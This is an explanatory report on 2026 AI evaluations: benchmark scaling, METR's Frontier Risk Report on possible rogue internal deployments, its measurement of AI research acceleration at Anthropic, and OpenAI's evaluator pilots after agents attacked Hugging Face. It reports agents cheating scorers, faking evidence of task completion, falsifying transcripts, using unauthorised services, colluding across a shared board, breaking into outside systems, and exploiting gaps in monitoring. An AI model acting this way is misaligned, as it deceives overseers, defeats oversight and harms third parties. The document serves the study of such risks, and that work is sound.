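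Benchmarks also change as models improve, because researchers design new ones to separate the best models of the day. Those released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. Many of them test maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Lewis suggests that this could explain some of the apparent acceleration in 2024. Epoch AI had found the same acceleration in METR's time horizons and in a separate maths index. Lewis replies that METR's suite similarly switches from very short tasks to longer ones that probably have a steeper slope, and that the trend bends at about that point.

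Time horizons have the same problem, even though their unit, hours, is a real one. METR estimated a time horizon of 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to hours, the step between these two versions of the same product would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

Epoch AI says its scale is linear, so a ten-point gain should be equally "impressive" anywhere on it, though other things people care about may not be linear in index points. That mostly restates the assumption Lewis is questioning. A better reply is that the intervals can be tested. Ten index points should multiply a model's odds of success by 2.7 on any benchmark with a slope of 0.1, whether the model starts at 20% or 60%. If the curve has the wrong shape, those predictions will fail, and researchers can change the curve. Nguyen and Fithian made a similar change for time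 horizons, replacing METR's straight-line conversion from human time to difficulty with a curve fitted to the data.

The index also predicts results on tests other than the benchmarks that go into it. According to Donahue, the ability scores in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons among models left out of the fit, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. A score that was only an artefact of its formula would be unlikely to do this well. However, the result shows only that some tests can predict another kind of test, so it does not answer Lewis's point that test results may not reflect capability.

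Lewis accepts that the objection leaves the order of models mostly intact, and the order is nearly all that many decisions about restricted models require. An evaluator can use the index to judge whether a new model is more capable than one already on sale without trusting the intervals between scores. The objection is much stronger against claims about the speed of progress. Anthropic's factors of 1.86 and 4.28 are ratios between intervals, measured at the top of the scale, where the company had the fewest suitable benchmarks. Epoch AI's estimate that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead in cyber also depends on extending a straight line, although the model's large lead on several newer benchmarks is evidence of a big improvement on any reasonable scale.

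## Testing unreleased models at four companies: METR's Frontier Risk Report

Outside evaluators usually test one model around the time of its release, but in early 2026 METR tried assessing whole companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, whether or not the public could use them. METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) on 19 May. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running on its own without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or protected one from a determined effort to shut it down.

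### Why assess a company?

In November 2025, METR announced a plan to assess each company periodically and combine the results into a public report on whether the industry as a whole posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of its AI systems. The idea grew out of METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, in which it tried to judge risk as well as measure ability.

METR sorts its evidence into means (what harmful things agents can do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the company's safeguards would stop them). Tests of a model can cover means and motive, but opportunity depends on the company. For example, one company might let a model edit a single project and have a person approve each change, while another gives the same model every permission an engineer has. The second company runs a much larger risk, but an evaluator who tests the model over the internet will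 get the same scores for both.

A test at release also comes too late to cover earlier internal use. If Claude Mythos Preview had been inclined to sabotage its developer, a test in the week of its announcement would have revealed this only after at least six weeks of internal use. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a misaligned model could use such a period to sabotage AI research, copy its own weights to outside computers or recruit human supporters. Some of this could happen even during training. The essay calls for treating powerful AI like research on dangerous pathogens, which requires strong security measures long before anyone uses the results.

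Events later in 2026 supported this argument. In July, OpenAI's internal models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) lists this alongside Anthropic's three incidents and a similar one at Meta. In the Meta incident, reported in August, a model reached the internet and compromised another company's systems. All of these incidents happened during the developers' own testing, so a check just before release would have come too late for any model that was not yet public.

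AI transparency laws in California, New York and the EU require developers to plan for the risks of using models internally and to write reports on those risks, as Maheshwari and colleagues explain. But developers write these reports about themselves, so there was still a gap for outside testing to fill. The presenter of 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a podcast episode about the pilot, was wrong to say that the laws cover models only once they go on sale.

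METR's pilot did not fully close that gap, because the companies' staff were already using the models it tested. If rounds are six months apart, the interval 80,000 Hours gives, a company could finish a model, use it internally for six weeks and release it without METR ever assessing it. Requiring outsiders to test every model before staff may use it would prevent this, but the rule would be hard to write because training produces a long series of checkpoints, which the developer has to use to find out whether the training is working. Charnock and colleagues instead want evaluators to work continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or important changes.

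### How the pilot worked

METR assessed all four companies over the same month, from 16 February to 16 March. The shared window matters because models improve fast. METR had found that the time horizon of recent models doubled every 89 days. At that rate, if two companies were equally advanced but one was tested in mid-February and the other in mid-May, the second company's models would have about twice the time horizon.

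Each company gave METR access to its best internal model or models, with the raw chain of thought, and shared a wide range of non-public information. METR's questionnaire covered what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI agents, and the pace of progress. The companies also gave METR some information about how they had designed and trained their models.

METR says its findings about capability drew on four of its own benchmarks, two outside benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges. One challenge was to hack METR's infrastructure, and another was to work out how to imitate sunlight. METR also tested public models, read the companies' published safety reports, and used the results of its three-week exercise inside Anthropic. An Anthropic employee had initiated that exercise separately from the pilot.

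METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. It runs to more than 300 pages, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, but they had no right to approve it. METR made minor edits in response to their comments, to correct details or add information.

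The report came out nine weeks after the window closed. If time horizons kept doubling at the same rate, they would have grown by about 65% by then, so the findings describe the companies as they were in February and March.

### What the agents could do

The best models completed almost all of METR's software tasks, even ones that would take a professional 10 or 20 hours, according to 80,000 Hours. METR therefore had too few hard tasks to find the models' limits. It had the same problem when it measured Mythos Preview's time horizon. Agents could also complete some of the weeks-long MirrorCode tasks, even though they had to rebuild each program in a different programming language without seeing the original code.

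METR found that agents did best on tasks where progress is easy to check, such as rebuilding a program, looking for vulnerabilities or making code run faster. On these tasks, an agent can make a small change, see whether the result improves, and try again. Without that feedback, agents often made errors of judgement that a competent person would probably have avoided. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as possible, but it made none in any of four runs.

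Agents were also weak at stealth and at predicting what an opponent would do. The researcher who worked inside Anthropic wrote 32 strategies for getting around its monitoring, half of them effective and half not. The best internal Anthropic models did little better than chance at identifying which were effective. With only 32 strategies, a score of 50% is compatible with a true accuracy of up to about 66%. The result therefore suggests that these models can't judge such strategies reliably, though they could still be moderately better than chance. It covers only one company's models.

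### Why an agent might try

The report documents 44 incidents in which agents went beyond their instructions, deceived people or both, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy newsletter. The incidents came from published safety reports, private reports by the companies and METR's own tests. METR rated each incident on how far the agent had knowingly overstepped and how hard it had tried to avoid detection. In one case, an agent presented a fake screenshot of a web app as proof that it had finished its task. Another agent, which had accidentally seen the correct answer, widened its stated margin of error so that its result would not look suspiciously precise.

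The number of incidents is a poor measure of how often agents misbehave, because it is not accompanied by the number of times they behaved well. A company that searches its records carefully will also find more incidents than one that doesn't.

METR's own tests give better evidence of how often models cheat. At least 16% of the apparently successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. At that rate, a model that seems to succeed in 50 of 100 such runs cheated in about eight of those 50, so its honest success rate is about 42%. The rate depends heavily on difficulty. On one programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts once the task was hard enough. Developers usually report much less cheating than this, and 80,000 Hours suggests that such high rates appear only on extremely difficult or impossible tasks.

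METR did not claim that agents had secret long-term plans, and it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain lasting power outside artificial scenarios. An agent is more likely to act without permission in order to finish a task. 80,000 Hours describes a case in which Opus 4.6 was supposed to use GPT-3.5, but the account it was given had no credit left. The model noted that the scoring program checked only the final output, so it searched online for a free AI model and used that instead. An agent with this habit inside an AI company might take computing power without permission because it needed more to complete a job.

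METR gave little weight to benchmarks that try to measure a model's inclinations directly, or to staged demonstrations of bad behaviour. This seems sensible. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that when a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught it to game the test. Cotra helped lead the work on the report, but the essay gives personal views.

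### The conclusion and METR's confidence in it

On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled.

METR combined the three kinds of evidence and wrote that internal agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments". This is a tentative claim about what agents could have done, not about anything METR saw them do. According to 80,000 Hours, it applies to all four companies.

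METR was more definite about the limit on the risk, writing that agents "did not have the means" to make such a deployment highly robust. It later said that its access and broad analysis let it state this limit without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

Showing that models lack an ability is difficult, though. Better elicitation might have brought out more skill, and an agent good enough to hide a large rogue deployment might also be able to hide that skill in a test. METR had some protection against this because it could read the models' raw reasoning and because several kinds of evidence all pointed to poor judgement. METR also expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months, and tentatively planned a second round for late 2026.

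### Tests and company statements

METR could check some of its findings by running models itself. For others, it needed information that only the companies had:

| Finding | METR's own evidence | Evidence from the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can complete long software projects when results are easy to check | Benchmarks and open-ended challenges | How staff used agents at work |
| Agents cheat and deceive on hard tasks | Cheating in METR's own tests | Incidents from published and private reports |
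| The best models need written reasoning for hard tasks | Tests without reasoning on four benchmarks | Details of how the models are built |
| Monitoring catches much harmful behaviour but has weaknesses | Three weeks of testing inside Anthropic | Descriptions of monitoring systems |

The findings on software skill and cheating would largely hold even if the companies had given METR nothing more than access to the models. The finding on monitoring depends much more on what the companies told METR. METR had tested monitoring from inside only at Anthropic, so its view of the monitoring at Google, Meta and OpenAI must have rested mostly on those companies' own descriptions.

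The most important statements that METR could not verify were the companies' assurances that they had not intentionally trained the models' written reasoning to look legible. These assurances don't rule out having done so by accident. METR expected monitoring of that reasoning to work, but if training had taught a model to write innocent-looking reasoning, a monitor would miss more than METR thought. Tests without reasoning can show that a model needs to write its reasoning down, but not that the written reasoning is honest. METR's experiments on how misleading the reasoning could be help, but an evaluator who has only the finished model can't see how the company trained it.

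A company has little reason to invent an embarrassing incident, so the private incident reports are probably accurate, although they may be incomplete. Reassuring statements about training or monitoring need more checking. Cotra argues that most of what companies say publicly about these topics is too vague to confirm or disprove, so outside investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence.

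### Why the companies can't be ranked

METR let companies anonymise information about themselves and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them on capabilities or safety. As a result, readers can't use the report to work out which company had the most capable model or the weakest safeguards.

METR didn't say whether Anthropic's Mythos Preview was one of the models it tested, and it didn't name the corresponding models from the other companies either. Mythos Preview was probably included, because the pilot called for each company's most capable models and Anthropic's staff were using it by 24 February at the latest, but this is a guess from the dates.

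Many of the examples that name a model involve Claude, partly because Anthropic published detailed incidents and invited a METR researcher into the company. This could make Anthropic's agents look like the worst behaved. 80,000 Hours warns against treating Anthropic as uniquely vulnerable, since it was the first company to let an outsider test its systems in this way.

The statements about AI use attributed to named companies are also hard to compare. Google told METR that it used AI assistance in "almost all work that involves writing code", which counts any work where AI helped at all. Anthropic said that AI wrote "a large percentage" of its code, which counts only the code that AI produced. OpenAI said only that AI was part of everyday research and development. All three statements could be true of companies with very different levels of automation.

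Anonymity may have made it easier to persuade four competitors to take part. But a company with poor safeguards gets the same collective verdict as one with good safeguards, so it has less reason to improve. A regulator would also need the private reports to know where to act.

### Criticisms and METR's replies

METR's own summary includes many of the main criticisms. The most serious is probably that any company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its non-public information. As Secure AI Now points out, this would leave no public record that the company had taken part. If a fifth company had joined, received an alarming private report and left, the public report would still describe four participants, and readers would think better of the industry than the evidence justified. METR allowed such withdrawals partly to maintain good working relationships with the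 companies.

Companies could also redact any non-public information about themselves. METR promised to disclose a redaction only if it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It stated that, apart from the cases noted in the report, nothing important to those conclusions was missing. METR acknowledged that this judgement was subjective and that several interesting details supporting its main claims had been removed without any specific note. The terms were clearer for METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

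METR also admitted that its need to stay on good terms with the companies affected smaller decisions. It had a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but a critic might ask whether METR would have left out flattering ones on the same grounds. A commenter on METR's summary complained more broadly that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does.

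METR replied that it stood by its conclusions and had never designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. It considered it a real improvement on earlier arrangements that the companies no longer had approval rights, and said future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and the public.

As a partial remedy, Cotra later proposed that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that readers can check their judgement and have to trust only that the evaluators are not lying. This would also help people spot evaluators who are too friendly to the companies, and let competitors learn from each other's safety practices, which they find legally and socially difficult to discuss in private. But it would work only if companies let evaluators publish the details, and Cotra accepts that some evidence will always have to stay private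 to protect trade secrets.

Secure AI Now wants Congress to make such assessments compulsory, without letting companies withdraw silently or approve the final report. A law could also cover companies that had not volunteered. It might make company staff more guarded with evaluators, who currently depend on their help, but voluntary terms give evaluators little security. When METR published its summary of GPT-5.6 Sol five weeks after the pilot report, OpenAI again had the right to approve the text.

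## Measuring AI research speed inside Anthropic: METR's assessment of October 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. METR staff had spent eleven weeks working with the company's internal records and researchers. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public got the conclusions without much of the reasoning.

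### Why testing the model is not enough

If AI models speed up the research that produces their successors, a new model could be in use before anyone has had time to assess the one before it. In the extreme case, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, AI builds better AI with little human involvement.

A capability test can show that a model writes good code for experiments, but not how much sooner the company finishes a better model by using it. Suppose a researcher takes two days to program an experiment that then runs for two weeks. A model that does the programming in an hour cuts the total from 16 days to about 14. If the experiment runs for only an hour, the same model cuts the total from about two days to two hours. An evaluator has to see how the company's researchers work to know which case is more common. It also needs figures for hiring and computing power, because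 more people and more chips would speed up progress without any help from AI. To show that progress has sped up, it needs scores and dates for earlier models, including those the company never released.

Simple measures of productivity can't replace this information. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but thought this almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, but others at METR disagreed.

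Asking people how much AI helps them also has problems. In a survey by METR (2026), the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but estimated that the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR had tentative reasons to doubt even these figures.

### What METR could check in the February risk report

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomy, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

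METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* mainly criticizes the survey for making "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)" the lowest available answer. Employees who put the chance at 45% and at 1% would have had to give the same answer. Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of them had never directly answered the question. The survey's title and wording also made clear to staff that its purpose was to help rule this ability out, which may have influenced their answers.

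METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument, which addressed only full automation. AI could greatly speed up progress without it. If models did all the programming, ran the experiments and analysed the results, people might still choose the direction of the research while everything else moved much faster.

METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, but agreed with that conclusion, mostly because of evidence from outside the report. METR had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and the public had used the model for months without any credible sign that it was automating a dangerous field of research.

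A review like this can check whether an argument follows from its evidence and whether the company has summarised that evidence fairly. METR learned about the missing answer from its correspondence with Anthropic, and expected the company to correct the report. But a reviewer mostly relies on the evidence the company chose to collect. For instance, METR received only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it could not judge for itself whether staff had felt pressure to change their answers. It recommended that Anthropic also track the efficiency of its algorithms and its spending on research. By August, METR was examining internal data of this kind.

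### The access Anthropic announced in October

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". It explained that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, so Anthropic wanted evaluators to see it and publish their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic said that evaluators should have expertise in testing the most advanced models, hold no equity in the company they assess, and be financially and operationally independent of it. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

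Six METR employees got company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, gives more of the terms. The team could use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues. The company compared this to the way regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. (A bank can't turn its examiners away, though, whereas Anthropic invited METR.)

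Anthropic gave up the right to veto what METR publishes, but it could still require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged communications and information about the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

These terms were new. Five days later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a short review they had agreed to do under the previous terms. The acceleration assessment, which had begun in August, also had different terms from those in the announcement, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

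| METR's work | What METR could use | Anthropic's rights over the text | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the automated research section, February report | The report, a private supplement and answers to questions | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| Review of the misalignment section, August report | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| Acceleration assessment, published in November | Internal data and staff interviews | Redaction of any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

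The assessment with the deepest access had the most evidence redacted, probably because the two reviews contained much less private information to remove. A review may therefore have no redactions only because the evaluator saw or repeated little that was secret.

### Eleven weeks of records and interviews

METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR also received measurements from different stages of training, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI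 in 2027* (2026).

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models. METR had the models' benchmark scores and the dates when most Anthropic employees first had access to them. These dates matter because an outsider who uses release dates will date models too late and miss any that are never released. But Anthropic ran the tests, so METR could not have noticed if the newest models got larger token budgets than the older ones, unless the records showed it.

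Anthropic could decline individual requests. Midway through the assessment, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this, so the public learned how fast Anthropic was improving its models but not how much of its computing power went to safety.

METR disclosed that it used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during or before this period and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic also had a lot at stake because it was planning to sell shares to the public later in November. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) described this as possibly the largest such sale ever. It isn't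 obvious which result would have suited the company best, since rapid progress could attract investors but also alarm regulators.

### How METR estimated the speed-up

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On this measure, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate.

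The ratio depends as much on the earlier rate as on the recent one. In a made-up example, scores rise by 15 points a year before October 2025 and by 28.5 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9. If the earlier period was unusually slow and the company's normal rate was 18 points a year, the speed-up over the normal rate is only about 1.6. METR recognised that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow.

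The interval is also narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. METR got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9 when it tried other reasonable analyses, including different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of these fitted the data about equally well. A ratio of 1.1 would mean hardly any speed-up. This illustrates Lewis's objection that claims about accelerating progress depend on how an index spaces the models.

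METR got a ratio of only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, in which case part of the jump is not real, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The unreleased models made the speed-up more convincing. According to Mowshowitz, adding the newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had given in a recent system card, and their results are inconsistent with a single large jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old rate. The public models alone could not rule out that pattern, and Opus 4.7 had seemed to support it. Checking it required access to the internal scores.

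METR's overall judgement also drew on the redacted evidence. Most of the team thought that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice the earlier rate, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. This estimate applies only to well-specified tasks of the kind that benchmarks can score. METR was unsure how far it applied to work in general, and many of the benchmarks were becoming too easy for the newest models.

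### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80%. This is AI's share of the increase in pace, not its share of the research. If the pace had doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would still be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI.

METR considered several other explanations for the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought that factors other than AI had probably mattered a lot when the acceleration began in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that researchers used to skip some experiments because each would take a day or two to program, but that with AI they tried far more ideas. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration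 was due to AI, and METR called its own estimate substantially uncertain.

AI was mostly helping people rather than replacing them. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, but researchers reported "signs of life", which suggested to them that such contributions could come soon.

If AI has really doubled the speed of progress, it must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the argument. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted text.) It has three steps:

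1. Models improve because of better algorithms and more training compute. If each used to supply half of the progress and compute keeps growing at the old rate, doubling the total requires algorithms to improve three times as fast. If algorithms supplied two-thirds, they need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's role.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, multiplying labour by 4 only doubles the rate of discovery, because the square root of 4 is 2. A rate 2 to 3 times as fast therefore requires 4 to 9 times as much effective labour.
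3. As researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, they need still more labour to keep up the new pace. Cotra guesses that the speed-up in labour is now about 10 times.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said that their best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. This is close to Cotra's figure of 10 but supports it only weakly, because staff voted with emoji reactions and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. The argument mainly shows that individual researchers can speed up a lot while the company speeds up much less.

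### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises it, the company crosses the threshold when its overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. An estimate of "around twice" is therefore close to the threshold.

In August, Anthropic publicly said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the company was less certain in the private version of the same risk report. There it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would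 have been more informative. The public statement may have been accurate, but only readers of the private version could tell how close the company was to its threshold.

In a review published alongside the assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra concluded that Anthropic now appeared to have crossed it. The company had recently told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's estimate does not fully settle whether the threshold has been crossed, because it compares recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate.

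### What Anthropic removed, and why

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a summary of the redactions. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The summary follows a transparency approach that METR published on 14 October. This approach let METR say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

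Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that the removed information could "accelerate other AI developers". This is a commercial argument but also a safety one. If the danger is that AI research is speeding up, a detailed account of how one company sped up its own could make the problem worse. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them on these grounds. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought them worth accepting if the report could not have been published without them.

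The argument is strong for a training method that rivals could copy. It is weaker for something like a growth rate, because rivals can't learn from it what to do, although they might infer that a line of research was working.

The case against the redactions is that readers can't check how METR drew its conclusions from the evidence. This matters more than it would for a simple measurement, because METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, and METR wrote that they had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. In September, Cotra described a much better outcome in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hacking incident, where a careful reader could interpret the published evidence about as well as Cotra could. With the October assessment, even Cotra could not evaluate METR's reasons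 for attributing most of the speed-up to AI, because Anthropic had redacted them.

METR may also be reluctant to complain. It acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

There are still some reasons to trust METR's conclusion. Anthropic's staff had seen the hidden evidence, and the company broadly agreed with METR. Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, which makes it less likely that the team read its own expectations into ambiguous data. These reasons can't replace the evidence, and they don't help much in determining the exact size of the speed-up or AI's share of it.

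### What the table of redacted evidence is good for

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The withheld items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing confidential information, but METR says the table and notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

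The table shows which conclusions have public support. Readers can partly scrutinize the claim that progress sped up, because METR published the index results and the range of alternatives. They mostly have to take the 80% figure on trust. The table also shows that METR looked for bottlenecks that might slow progress, so the public version deliberately leaves out detail about them.

A reader still can't tell from the table how strong each hidden item was or whether the items agreed. Five measures that all pointed to a doubling would be much stronger evidence if they came from separate data than if they came from the same few training runs. The table is more useful to someone with the power to request the missing material, because it shows what to request.

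Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report on 27 November. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, calling the difficulty of verifying METR's work "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, accepting that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets but pointing out that Anthropic could still show them to a committee in confidence. That seems right, since a few legislators reading the report privately would be unlikely to speed up a rival. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

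## Evaluators working inside OpenAI: the pilots of November 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for six days. On 16 November it announced longer assessments by four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They will see training records and internal models that pre-release testers rarely see, but their access falls well short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Most of their work also concerns how models behave rather than how capable they are.

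### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to take ExploitGym, a hacking test in which some tasks are impossible. The agents were based on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that the company calls highly persistent. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents responded to the impossible tasks. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages on a shared board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.

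Many of these agents were looking for a general way to fool the program that scored their work. About 700 eventually joined an attack on Hugging Face, even though they recognised that it was outside their task. The attack seems to have been aimed at learning how the scorer worked rather than stealing answers. Much of the effort was pointless, because the agents were trying to get past a check that, as far as METR knows, OpenAI had never put in place.

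OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal agent traffic. But Charnock and colleagues point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests involved. A high coverage figure can therefore still leave out the most dangerous kind of activity.

METR found that the agents in the incident reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone, partly because some of them risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. A test that runs each agent separately would have underestimated what they could do.

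### Six days on site

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research did the investigation. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July. In their first report, they questioned how OpenAI had assembled the data, so the company invited them back in early August. In their second, they noted that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI brought them back again in mid-August and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. An evaluator working remotely could have asked for the same things, but probably not as quickly.

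The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, a copy of the messages, and unusually high rate limits. They still could not do several things that a full investigation would require:

- They could not put questions to the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data.
- They could not read everything. The transcripts were so long that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.
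- About 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of those the researchers examined.
- Earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's planned fixes were all out of scope.

METR did not see OpenAI's report on the incident before publication and did not check its claims. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) described the two reports together, so readers could easily have thought METR's report confirmed OpenAI's.

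OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR says that, apart from the cases it noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The public report gave readers much more evidence than METR's later assessment of research speed at Anthropic.

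The investigation established what the agents did but not why OpenAI's training produced agents that would do it. The Decoder reported that METR wants independent investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months.

### Would testing the final model have caught it?

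A month after METR's report, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing a model's final checkpoint could not have caught the incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It also made familiar general arguments for embedding evaluators, namely that internal use carries risks, that those risks depend on the company's controls, and that models can recognise tests.

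The argument is strongest for the unreleased model, which had no final checkpoint for outsiders to test. It is a little too strong for GPT-5.6 Sol, because METR had already found in its pre-release test that the model tended to cheat, an underlying cause of the incident. But without access to OpenAI's systems, METR could not have found that the company's supposedly isolated agents could communicate, or that the monitors were not running on these tests.

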